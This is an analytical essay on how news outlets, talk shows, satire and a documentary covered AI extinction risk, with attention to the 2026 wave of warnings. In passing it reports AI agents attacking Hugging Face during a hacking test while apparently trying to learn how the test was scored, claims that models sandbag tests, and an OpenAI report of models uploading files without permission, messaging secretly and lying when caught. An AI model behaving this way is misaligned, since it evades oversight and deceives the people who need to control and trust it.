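OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the amount and tone of coverage soon changed. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after. They used Google to search 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including those of the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, and found 5,846 articles mentioning AI. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, though Google may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase.

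The researchers used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as one person warning another. After ChatGPT's release, the share of labels that marked warnings tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

A sentence about danger can also describe AI as a protection against it, so two people then read 400 of the labelled sentences, half from each period. The first reader judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the second in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sample.

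ChatGPT may not have caused all of this, because the later six months also included the first widely reported call to pause AI development. Ryazanov and colleagues made no claim about causes.

Coverage was much more positive in a larger collection of articles from an overlapping period. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 24,827 English-language articles about language models such as ChatGPT, published between January 2018 and November 2023. Software grouped the articles into 100 clusters of similar texts, and pairs of researchers gave each cluster a topic. The most common topics were technology development by companies (19% of the articles) and regulation and security (16%). A second program classed the tone of 66% of the articles as neutral, 28% as positive and 6% as negative.

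Part of the explanation is that 12% of the collection came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company press releases. The two studies also measured different things. If a reporter describes a scientist's warning of extinction in neutral language, a program that rates tone may classify the article as neutral. Articles on regulation and security were clearly less positive in tone than those on business.

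### What automated coding can miss

Counting mentions does not show what a journalist thought of the risk. GPT-4o could list extinction among the harms in a column that ridicules the idea that AI will kill everyone. Counting mentions also gives the same weight to an article that mentions extinction once, in its last paragraph, as to one with extinction in the headline.

The results also depend on the categories. In Allaham and colleagues' first study, 6.7% of North American articles that named a harm covered existential risk. In their second, 20.0% of American articles covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a much wider category that includes poorly performing chatbots as well as the end of civilisation. An advocate for AI safety could quote the higher figure and a sceptic the lower one, although both figures describe largely the same news.

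Language models also make mistakes that are hard to notice in a collection of this size. The instructions printed in the six-region study wrongly define existential threats as unequal access to AI. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead, because it found about 36 of the 38 existential risks in the hand-sorted sample. It also added about 12 harms that the researchers had put in other categories, so the published shares for existential risk may be slightly too high. It did so badly on six other categories, including system failures and the concentration of power, that the researchers left them out of their comparison.

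Xian and colleagues rated tone with a program trained on posts from Twitter, where people express approval and anger more openly than reporters do. The program may therefore have classified some subtly critical articles as neutral.

Many articles were missing from the software analysis. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26% of the articles they wanted for the first study and 17.5% for the second, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* because of paywalls, and acknowledged that such papers may have more influence on elite debate than the free sites. All four studies analysed only written articles, leaving out the radio and television programmes from which many people get their news.

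### The waves of coverage since 2023

Journalists were writing about dangerous thinking machines long before ChatGPT. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* quotes newspapers of the 1940s that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the machines might end up in control. In 2023, the warnings began to come from well-known people in the AI industry.

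In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model about a week earlier. The signatories included Elon Musk and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, then left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which gave reporters a simple and surprising story about companies warning against their own products.

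Governments and product launches also drove coverage that year. Xian and colleagues found that articles on regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May 2023, just after the White House met the heads of technology companies. Articles about companies' technology had surged in February, when Google introduced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft updated its search engine Bing.

The next prompt for coverage was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in September 2025. They argue that anyone who builds an AI far more capable than people, using anything like present methods, will cause human extinction. The blunt title gave journalists an occasion to explain an argument Yudkowsky had been making for many years.

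The wave of coverage in September 2026 began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of extinction above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then warned that a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the internet within a year, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed calls to slow development.

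None of the basic claims were new, as Prospect points out, so new arguments cannot explain the size of the wave. The magazine suggests that the resignation was the final straw for a public already uneasy about the speed of AI development. Recent hacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had also made it easier to believe that AI could escape control.

By November, some of the coverage was about the fears themselves, as in Komsomolskaya Pravda's report on how many Russians thought them justified.

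In December, the Irish Times columnist Jennifer O'Connell (2026) complained in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* that the people issuing warnings never seem able to name a project or company that someone could shut down. That week's alarm had come from technology companies urging the adoption of post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. That danger is quite different from AI escaping control, which suggests that she, at least, had started to treat separate warnings about technology as one. Her column alone doesn't show that the public had also grown tired of them.

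### Whom reporters quote

A small group of experts has shaped AI news for decades. Ryazanov and colleagues describe earlier research on 30 years of coverage in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which ten scholars received 70% of the media attention given to AI scholars. Only 6% of the experts were women, and journalists favoured people in industry over academics. After ChatGPT's release, business and political leaders became more prominent in sentences about AI. Xian and colleagues summarise a study of newspaper coverage from 1977 to 2019, which found that the views of ordinary citizens were largely absent.

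Prospect similarly complains that journalists covering AI in September 2026 assumed the people building it must know best and did little to examine where their claims came from. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters, it says, either ignored critics of the industry or gave them a separate slot for sceptics. When Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the response was astonishment rather than a question about how anyone could arrive at such a number.

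That question matters because people who are good at building a system aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects on the world. An engineer at Anthropic may know better than any outsider how the company's models behave in tests. But whether those models will kill everyone also depends on things like what governments do and how secure weapons are, and she may know no more about those than other people do.

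Dissenting experts did appear. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions are guesses rather than facts, and suspects that some of the alarm is marketing. But that article is a philosophy column, and most of the other scepticism described here also comes from columns, essays or blogs, so someone who read only news reports might have missed it. Prospect's complaint is plausible, but none of the four content analyses counted how often dissenters appear.

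When almost all experts agree on a subject, quoting dissenters can mislead readers by making a fringe opinion look respectable. But forecasts of AI catastrophe vary so widely that the disagreement is the most important fact about them, and a report quoting only one side leaves it out.

### How reporters present the odds of extinction

During the September wave, journalists gave inconsistent accounts of the best-known estimate, which was more than 10%. Prospect attributed it to Hubinger and said it covered the next decade. The Irish Times attributed it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic and gave the deadline as 2030. The Irish Times may have combined Hubinger's number with a phrase from Coxon, who had written that AI developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

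The confusion makes a large difference because, if the danger stayed constant from year to year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by 2030. The article's headline is about whether there is any point in paying into a pension, and a reader deciding this would want to know which figure was right.

The Irish Times also reported other forecasts for comparison. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In another study, a group of 89 experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. The first figure is about 80 times the second, but the two groups were considering different events over different periods. The second group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the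 population at 2.1%.

Véliz takes the spread of these numbers as a sign that "we are clueless", although she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Such percentages can mislead even when reporters copy them correctly, because an estimate of human extinction looks as precise in a headline as a weather forecast but can't be checked in the same way. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on many days, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. A reporter can reduce the problem by stating what event the number refers to, by what date, and whether it came from a method or a personal impression.

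### Did journalists repeat the industry's claims?

The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the American press of spreading the AI industry's fantasies. He argues that companies benefit from talk of doom because it makes their software seem more powerful than it is and builds support for laws that protect them from competition. He says it also distracts the public from present harms. Media owners benefit too, he argues, because stories about the apocalypse attract readers without challenging anyone rich. According to Bode, the wave of coverage was based entirely on comments by chief executives and the impressions of one man who had worked at Anthropic for four months, none of whom offered any evidence.

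In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, Mark O'Connell (2026) argues that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment.

These motives are a good reason to check a claim but do not show that it is false, since a company can also profit from a true warning. Bode also attacks a weaker claim than the one at issue. He writes as if the press had reported that software was conscious and about to kill everyone. Prospect quotes resignation posts that accuse companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and such a system could be dangerous without being conscious if it pursued a harmful goal competently enough that people could not stop it.

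The content analyses partly support him on neglected harms. Only 1.9% of the articles naming a harm covered AI's use of energy and water, one of the subjects he wants reporters to pursue. But 25.3% covered economic harm such as job losses, more than three times the share for existential risk. At least until October 2024, coverage of extinction had not displaced coverage of jobs, though the balance may have been different in September 2026.

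Journalists can defend much of the coverage as ordinary news judgement. If an engineer resigned from an aircraft manufacturer and said that its new plane would crash, an editor would not wait for proof before reporting it. She would consider whether the engineer was in a position to know, whether colleagues agreed, and how many people would be in danger if he was right. The warnings of September 2026 were newsworthy by all three criteria, because a second Anthropic researcher, a Nobel laureate and the heads of rival companies supported at least part of them. Even TechCentral.ie, which mocks earlier panics about technology, calls warnings from AI's own architects "a genuinely new development worth watching". The public has an interest in knowing what the makers of a product believe about it, even if they are wrong.

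This defence justifies reporting the warnings, but not presenting them as established. In the aircraft story, a reporter could ask which part was faulty, and an inspector could examine it. Nobody can inspect a prediction of extinction that way, but reporters can check related claims. For instance, they could investigate the hacks by AI agents to find out what the systems did and whether anyone had told them to. They could also ask each insider what money they stood to gain and which projects they wanted the government to stop. A report that left all this out would deserve Bode's criticism, even if its author was right to cover the story.

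Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage of the debate over AI risk leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Journalists cannot fully solve this, because the experts they interview disagree and no one knows how AI will develop. But they can separate what investigators have confirmed from what forecasters are guessing, so that readers don't mistake a dispute about the future for one about what has already happened.

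TechCentral.ie cites a 1999 paper by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who argued that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear, but the actual risk did not. If the same is true of AI, several weeks of careful articles about extinction could frighten people almost as much as careless ones.

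## What happens when AI safety appears on talk shows?

American talk shows have presented AI risk in long interviews, edited comic segments and monologue jokes, and viewers can learn very different amounts from each. The long interviews explain how AI works and why some researchers fear it. The jokes usually contain one or two facts about AI and are otherwise about President Trump or technology executives. No published study appears to have measured whether any of these segments changed viewers' opinions, so the best evidence comes from research on comedy about other subjects.

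Guests were warning about AI on talk shows well before the wave of news in September 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari appeared with Stephen Colbert in March 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton spoke to Jon Stewart in October 2025. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who co-founded Rethink Priorities, joined the comedian Ronny Chieng on *The Daily Show* that December. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI, had also been on *The Daily Show* by March 2026.

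### Long interviews

Hinton was a guest on Stewart's podcast, *The Weekly Show*, which allows much longer conversations than *The Daily Show*. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI* (2025), Stewart began by saying that AI seemed to him "just a slightly more flattering search engine". Hinton then explained at length how machines learn before the two discussed what Stewart called the "it will kill us all" part.

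Hinton's example was a neural network that detects whether a picture contains a bird. The lowest layer of artificial neurons registers how bright each pixel is. The next layer detects short edges, where a bright patch meets a dark one. Higher layers detect edges that meet in a point, which might be a beak. Layers above those detect a possible beak and a possible eye in the right positions.

The network learns these detectors from pictures, without anyone writing them by hand. It starts with random connections between its neurons, so at first it can only guess. A method called backpropagation then works out, for every connection at once, whether to strengthen or weaken it to bring the answer closer to the right one. After many pictures, the network has formed detectors, including some that people find very hard to interpret. Language models learn in a similar way by predicting the next word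 in a text.

This explanation gives listeners a reason to take the safety argument seriously. If engineers don't write the rules a system follows, they can't simply read them to find out what it will do. Hinton added that companies train chatbots to behave well by having people rate their answers, but that this shaping is "fairly superficial" and someone else can undo it. He also said he became alarmed in early 2023 because a thousand copies of a network can each read a different part of the internet and then combine what they have learned, which people cannot do.

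Hinton had a harder time explaining why a capable machine might turn hostile. He separated people's misuse of AI, which he considered more urgent, from the danger of AI itself taking over. Stewart said he was really worried about misuse, but that AI turning on humans was "harder for me to wrap my head around". He assumed that a machine would need to be sentient, and rather egotistical, to do so. Hinton asked why he connected sentience with turning on humans, and the conversation moved on to what a mind is. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll shared Stewart's priorities.

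A long interview leaves time for corrections but doesn't guarantee scrutiny. When Stewart called neural networks "the thing that's going to kill us all in 10 years", Hinton agreed, then added, "Not necessarily kill us all, but maybe." Hinton also said that AI systems already pretend to be less capable during tests, and Stewart responded with astonishment and a joke but didn't ask how researchers knew.

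Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was interviewed on *The Daily Show* on 5 October 2026. BroadwayWorld's *THE DAILY SHOW with Jon Stewart to Feature Jacob Coxon* describes an episode that opened with jokes about technology executives and later turned to Coxon, who discussed hacking and possible biological attacks. In between, Stewart held a mock interview with Meta's chatbot, Muse, and claimed, deadpan, that it had left him feeling much better. BroadwayWorld's *Jon Stewart Grills Meta's Muse AI Chatbot on THE DAILY SHOW* describes this remark as undercutting the segment's wider scepticism about AI's promises.

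Coxon told Stewart about the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a group of OpenAI's agents. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no one had instructed them" to carry it out. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills at the time, and the evaluation group METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. A viewer who knew this might still find the attack alarming, but would be less likely to think the agents had decided to fight humanity.

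Coxon was also more measured than the headlines about him. According to RadarOnline, he said that people inside Anthropic ask whether the model they train a year from now could take over the world, and that they currently answer "probably not". He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he thought the race pushed companies to skip oversight. RadarOnline is a celebrity news site, so its paraphrases deserve some caution. Stewart said he was "dumbstruck" and asked how many people in the industry had spoken out: "Ten of you? Fifteen?"

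Stewart has also given long interviews to people with other concerns. In April 2026, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor discussed AI and the future of work with him (MIT, *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*, 2026). In July, the author Cory Doctorow argued that the industry depends on inflated expectations, and he and Stewart also discussed surveillance and the exploitation of workers (BroadwayWorld, *THE WEEKLY SHOW WITH JON STEWART Tackles AI With Cory Doctorow*). On this podcast, at least, existential risk did not crowd out present harms. But someone who heard only Hinton would come away with a very different idea of the problem from someone who heard only Doctorow.

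Joe Rogan's podcast is even more conversational, and its guests are often not experts on the subject they discuss. In late September 2026, Rogan told the comedian Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble." According to RadarOnline's *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (2026), he compared AI to *1984*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and asked what would happen when AI systems moved on from breaking into websites to taking over the power grid. Listeners heard that a host they may trust was frightened, but in the quoted remarks he did not explain how an AI system could seize a power grid or what might stop it.

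### Interviews that producers edit

In an edited comic segment, the crew records an interview and broadcasts only the parts that work. The guest cannot control which answers air and may not know what the jokes will be. Wildeford described his own filming in the comments on a forum post, *Peter Wildeford featured on the Daily Show about the risks from AI* (MartinBerlin, 2025). He said Chieng had "a bit of a script" but improvised a lot, while he had no script himself and did not know what was in Chieng's. They recorded many takes, so he could adapt his answers as he went.

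That process helps a guest with a difficult argument, who can use several attempts to find a sentence that is both accurate and short. On live television, an expert cannot take back a confusing answer. But an editor may keep the short sentence and cut the qualification after it. One forum member thought the finished segment had mentioned many real dangers and stayed funny "without making it all look ridiculous". He was probably easier to please than most viewers, because the people in the thread were congratulating Wildeford on getting the subject onto television.

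Serious programmes also edit interviews. On 27 September 2026, the magazine programme *CBS Sunday Morning* broadcast a report by David Pogue on whether AI could kill everyone. CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) lists Kokotajlo, Hinton and the AI expert Alex Turner as the guests who discussed the dangers. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, discussed whether to take the recent warnings seriously. The report partly avoids the fault that *Prospect* found in that month's news, because it included both the warnings and the question of whether to believe them. However, viewers could easily mistake the number of guests on each side for the balance of opinion among experts.

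### Monologue jokes

A monologue joke has only a few seconds to establish its subject, so it relies on what the audience already knows. Bill Maher still included one useful explanation in his monologue on HBO's *Real Time* on 17 April 2026. He said Anthropic was withholding its Claude Mythos model from the public because a system trained to fix security flaws also knows "how to do the hacking". TV Insider's *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning* also quotes his demand "to shut the whole thing down" until people could work out what was going on.

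Maher then said that AI had "a 20% chance of extinction" and compared this to the odds of Trump beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. The comparison is a good way to show that an event with a 20% chance can easily happen. But in the quoted passage, he did not say whose estimate it was or what period it covered. Much of the rest consisted of insults about the social skills of Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman.

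In his monologue on 17 September, Jimmy Kimmel discussed a new OpenAI report about models that had disobeyed their users. He said AI systems had uploaded files without permission and secretly communicated on message boards, "like a bunch of teenagers". In the rest of the comparison, quoted by TheWrap, he said AI ignores instructions, lies when caught and needs to go to military school.

The joke conveyed the main facts in a form that viewers would probably remember. But the comparison could mislead them, because teenagers usually grow out of such behaviour on their own, while AI systems may need changes to how they are made. The joke also needed AI to be nearly 13, so Kimmel had little reason to check his claim that the technology was born in 2014. On Stewart's podcast, Hinton had dated the method behind it to the 1980s.

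Other jokes took the danger for granted and focused on politicians. On 21 September, Stewart mocked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for contradicting himself about how much water data centres use, then mocked Trump's investments in AI companies. TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Pauses After He Mocks Trump's Relationship With His Kids* quotes his conclusion that "We're all going to die" because a billionaire wanted more money. Stewart gave viewers a reason Trump might oppose regulation, but his conclusion didn't explain why AI could kill them.

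Comedy was better at explaining the politics of regulation. On 30 September, the *Daily Show* host Jordan Klepper mocked an AI accord that technology executives had signed at the White House and that Trump called "morally binding". Klepper told viewers that the companies would police themselves and that there would be no federal guardrails, according to TheWrap's *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*. These facts would matter to the many Americans who want stricter rules, and they are easy to miss in a news report about a signing ceremony.

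Five days later, Stewart played a clip of Senator Ted Cruz saying he would prefer American killer robots to Chinese ones. Stewart offered a third option, "No killer robots", according to The Daily Beast's *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift*. The joke challenges the assumption that one country must build dangerous systems because another will, but it doesn't address the difficulty Cruz raised, which is how the United States could persuade China to stop.

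A longer monologue can explain more. On 30 November, Jon Stewart spent over ten minutes on Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after removing him, according to the running times in The Daily Show's *Jensen Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026). He traced the argument that Nvidia needs Huang, OpenAI and Anthropic need Nvidia's chips, and America needs those companies to stay ahead of China. BroadwayWorld's *Jon Stewart on Jensen Huang's Return and the AI Race With China* quotes his objection to letting "unelected misanthropes" rebuild the world with technology nobody understands. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart attempts to get to the bottom of the NVIDIA scandal* (2026) summarized the segment with his phrase for the arrangement, "precarious civilizational Jenga".

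That explanation did trace a chain of dependence, but the danger it described was the power of a few executives. A host can get an immediate laugh with a clip of an executive contradicting himself. A host joking about a machine that pursues the wrong goal has no such clip and would have to explain the goal first. Jokes about AI therefore tend to move from what the technology might do to who is in charge of it.

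### Daytime television and party politics

On *The View*, an ABC daytime show in which a panel of women discusses the news, the discussion of AI moved from jobs to extinction within four months. In May 2026, the hosts discussed a clip of a student who was booed for praising AI at a graduation ceremony. RadarOnline's *The View's Joy Behar Warns AI Could Destroy the Country* (2026) reports that Joy Behar asked what the country's leaders would do "when 80 percent of the world is out of work", while Sunny Hostin wanted young people to embrace the technology.

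By 14 September, the hosts of *The View* were discussing the warnings from inside the AI industry. Whoopi Goldberg suspected that the warnings were increasing because "something has happened already", according to *'The View': Whoopi Thinks Recent AI Warnings Mean 'Something Has Happened Already'* (Ortiz, 2026). OpenAI had in fact disclosed such an event, the Hugging Face attack, in July, but a viewer who didn't know that could have taken her remark as a hint that the companies were hiding a disaster.

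Sara Haines made the clearest case for regulation on 24 September, when she said that people should take AI risk as seriously as nuclear materials and that there was no need to risk "complete annihilation to put some basic safeguards in place". Behar immediately added that the country needed "leaders who have more than a double-digit IQ", and Hostin attacked Trump for dismissing the danger as a hoax. RadarOnline's *The View's Joy Behar Makes Brutal Dig at Trump* (2026) put Behar's insult in its headline rather than Haines's argument.

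The day before, the panel had laughed about Trump's plan to rename AI "super intelligence". OK! Magazine's *'The View' Hosts Crack Up at Donald Trump’s Suggestion to Rename AI* (2026) reports that Haines warned in the same discussion that the Pentagon's computer systems were not ready for AI attacks. She also described a Chinese government operation that had used AI to investigate religious leaders and diaspora communities in the United States. People who know a programme through its most shared clips would be more likely to see the joke than the warning.

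Such exchanges may lead viewers to associate worry about AI with one party. *Midterms Pitch* (Fondacaro, 2026), a post on the conservative site NewsBusters, accused Behar of "falsely" suggesting that only Democratic politicians wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe. Fondacaro has a partisan interest in the complaint, but the suggestion would be wrong if applied to the public, since most Republicans also want more regulation. Kimmel complained that people "just line up behind whatever Trump randomly blurts out" on AI, but his own jokes about Trump may have encouraged viewers to take the opposing side.

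### Who hears it, and who decides

Reliable audience figures for these segments are scarce. *The Daily Show* advertises "an audience of over 51M across social media platforms", but does not say whether this means followers, views or individual people. Someone who follows the programme on several platforms might be counted several times, and most followers will not have watched any given segment, so the figure doesn't measure how many people heard Coxon.

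Hosts also do not choose their subjects alone. In April 2024, Stewart said Apple had refused to let him discuss AI on his earlier programme for its streaming service (Morris, 2024, *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence*). He said this while interviewing Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, and said Apple had also asked him not to invite her. This is only Stewart's account, but Apple is a technology company with an interest in how people see AI.

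Fewer late-night comedy hosts may also be left to carry such segments in future. CinemaBlend's *John Oliver And Seth Meyers Weigh In On Trump Hating Kimmel* reports that Colbert's show was cancelled and that Kimmel's contract ends in May 2027.

### Baum's theory of soft news

*Soft News Goes to War* (2003), by the political scientist Matthew Baum, gives the best-known account of why such programmes might matter. Baum starts from the fact that many people think following politics isn't worth the effort. Soft news producers want to keep those people entertained, so they choose political stories they can tell as drama, with heroes, villains and victims. The audience then learns something about politics as a by-product of being entertained.

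Carol, the office manager at the plumbing firm, would turn off a Senate hearing on AI. But she watches Kimmel for the celebrity guests, and while waiting for them she learns, with no extra effort, that AI systems have been sending each other secret messages. Because she now knows a little about the subject, she may read the article the next time she sees a headline about AI agents.

Baum tested the idea mainly on foreign crises. Using American surveys, he found that people who watched more soft news followed wars and similar crises more closely, especially if they otherwise paid little attention to politics. He did not expect the same for subjects that are hard to dramatize, such as trade negotiations. For AI, his theory predicts that soft news will cover extinction, escaped agents and fired executives, but not the technical standards for audits. Talk shows in 2026 largely fit this prediction.

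Markus Prior challenged Baum's theory in *Any Good News in Soft News?* (2003). He asked Americans which kinds of programme they preferred and found that soft news was less popular than both traditional news and pure entertainment. He also found only limited evidence that people who liked soft news knew more about politics. If Prior was right, most of the people Baum hoped to reach were watching programmes with no politics in them.

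Baum replied that quizzes about facts can miss what viewers gain, because someone may form an opinion while watching and later forget the information behind it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since attitudes can change for many reasons. It is also less encouraging for anyone who wants informed support for regulation, because a viewer who remembers only that AI is frightening might support either a useful law or a useless one.

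Another difficulty is that people choose what they watch. Viewers of *The Daily Show* tend to be interested in politics already, so they are not the audience Baum had in mind. In 2004, the National Annenberg Election Survey found that *Daily Show* viewers knew more about the presidential campaign than people who watched no late-night comedy. *The View* and Rogan's podcast come closer to the programmes Baum's theory describes, because they mix politics with celebrities, health and sport.

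Comedy can leave people more cynical. For *The Daily Show Effect* (2006), Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris showed college students clips about the candidates in the 2004 presidential election. Compared with other students, those who saw *The Daily Show* rated both candidates more negatively and trusted the electoral system less, yet felt more confident that they understood politics. Jokes about an incompetent government and untrustworthy companies might have a similar effect on viewers who already doubt that either will control AI. They could make people want more rules but feel less confident that anyone would enforce them.

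### What research on satire found

Satirists have sometimes taught people about dull and complicated policies. In 2011, Stephen Colbert set up a real super PAC, an American political group that can raise unlimited money if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Over many months on *The Colbert Report*, he used it to demonstrate the rules, with a former head of the Federal Election Commission as his lawyer. Bruce Hardy and colleagues studied the results in *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (2014), using a December 2012 telephone survey of about 1,200 American adults.

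Hardy and colleagues found in a survey that people who watched *The Colbert Report* felt better informed about campaign finance and answered more questions about it correctly. The relationship was stronger than for other news sources, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as education and other media use. But they did not assign anyone to watch the programme, so people who were already curious about campaign finance may have been more likely to follow Colbert's story, and no adjustment can fully rule this out. The story also ran for months, whereas most AI monologues last a few minutes.

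Amy Becker and Leticia Bode's *Satire as a Source for Learning?* (2018) avoids the problem of selection by randomly assigning participants to different coverage of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Some saw John Oliver's comedy from *Last Week Tonight*, and others saw a conventional news report. Tests showed that participants learned about as much from the satire as from the news. Jokes therefore don't have to get in the way of an explanation, although Oliver's segment contained much more explanation than a typical monologue.

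For *Climate as Comedy* (2015), Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight randomly assigned participants to watch climate change coverage from *The Daily Show* or *The Colbert Report*, or an unrelated video. Both satirical programmes made people more certain that global warming was happening, even though Colbert, who played a conservative commentator, expressed the message through irony.

Their second experiment, *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), used a segment in which Oliver made fun of television debates that give one scientist and one sceptic equal time. He staged a debate with 97 scientists and three sceptics instead. Viewers became more likely to believe in global warming and to think that most scientists did too. The effect was stronger among people with little interest in the subject, which supports Baum's idea that entertainment can reach inattentive people, at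 least once they are watching.

These studies give good reason to think that talk shows can teach concrete facts about AI. A viewer of Klepper's monologue could learn that the White House accord had no legal force, just as Oliver's viewers learned about net neutrality. Longer segments such as Hinton's interview might teach more, but only to people who keep listening. An experiment that asks participants to watch a whole clip cannot show how many people would finish it at home.

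The climate experiments are weaker evidence about whether talk shows can change people's beliefs about extinction from AI. Oliver's crowd of scientists worked because nearly all climate scientists agree, and he could show that agreement in a single image. Experts on AI disagree widely, so an accurate version of the segment would have to show that disagreement. Many Americans also already think AI could endanger humanity, so a segment has less room to persuade them than it would with an unfamiliar idea. Talk shows may have more influence on how often people think about the danger, because they can remind viewers who already believe in it but tuned in for something else.

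Polls cannot isolate the effect of these programmes, because viewers also heard about AI from news reports, politicians and friends. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to watch Coxon's interview, Kimmel's monologue, a news report on the same events or unrelated comedy. They could question everyone beforehand, immediately afterwards and a few weeks later.

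## Do documentaries, films and online videos change minds?

Films about climate change made viewers more concerned, at least in the short term, but there is little sign that they changed national opinion. The best-known documentary about AI risk, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, sold few cinema tickets in March 2026 and reached Netflix in September, in the same week as many news stories about AI escaping human control. Any estimate of the film's effect on public opinion has to separate it from the effect of that news.

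### How *The AI Doc* is built

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell. He appears in it as an expectant father and begins by asking experts what AI is. Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human* describes the experts hesitating and struggling to answer.

Roher then interviews pessimists, who explain how AI could end in catastrophe, followed by optimists, who expect it to improve medicine, education and climate technology. He asks both groups whether they would have a child now. Some of the pessimists hesitate, while the optimists say there has never been a better time to be born. A third part explains language models as complex systems for recognising patterns. It touches only briefly on the data and cheap labour behind them, according to a hostile Russian review, ITZine's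 *The AI Doc обещает разобрать ИИ, но путается в страхах и оптимизме*.

Company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appear late in the film, after viewers have heard the worst accusations and the biggest promises. Elon Musk agreed to take part but never turned up, and Mark Zuckerberg did not reply, according to Screen Anarchy's *The AI Doc*. Roher ends up between the two camps, hence the "apocaloptimist" of the title.

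Most critics liked the film, but only moderately. On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of 57 reviews were positive, while Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gave it 65 out of 100. Screen Anarchy found the film's middle position frustratingly noncommittal on the surface but thought it reflected real uncertainty. According to LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*, *Variety* called the film frightening but necessary, and the *New York Times* thought it often interesting but more confusing than clarifying. If the *Times* is right, some viewers may finish the film more worried but no clearer about which laws they want.

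ITZine also complained that the pessimists' part of the film resembles an advertisement for AI companies, which sell their products through fear. Karl Bode made the same criticism of newspapers in September. The criticism fits this film less well because the executives then have to answer questions on camera, though the reviewer thought Roher's questions were too easy.

### How many people saw it

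Focus Features opened *The AI Doc* in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The film took $646,020 in its first weekend, 61% less in its second, and $1,271,825 in its first two weeks (The Numbers, *The AI Doc*). If a ticket cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people went, or roughly one American in 3,200. Two months earlier, *Melania*, a film about the First Lady, opened to about $7 million, which Fortune (2026) describes as the best opening weekend for a non-concert documentary in 14 years. *The AI Doc* did poorly by comparison, though cinema audiences for documentaries are generally small.

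Streaming could have brought the film many more viewers. It reached Peacock on 15 May and Netflix on 15 September, according to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026). The Center for Humane Technology, the campaign group behind the film's outreach, wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure includes everyone with access, and most subscribers never watch most of the films on offer.

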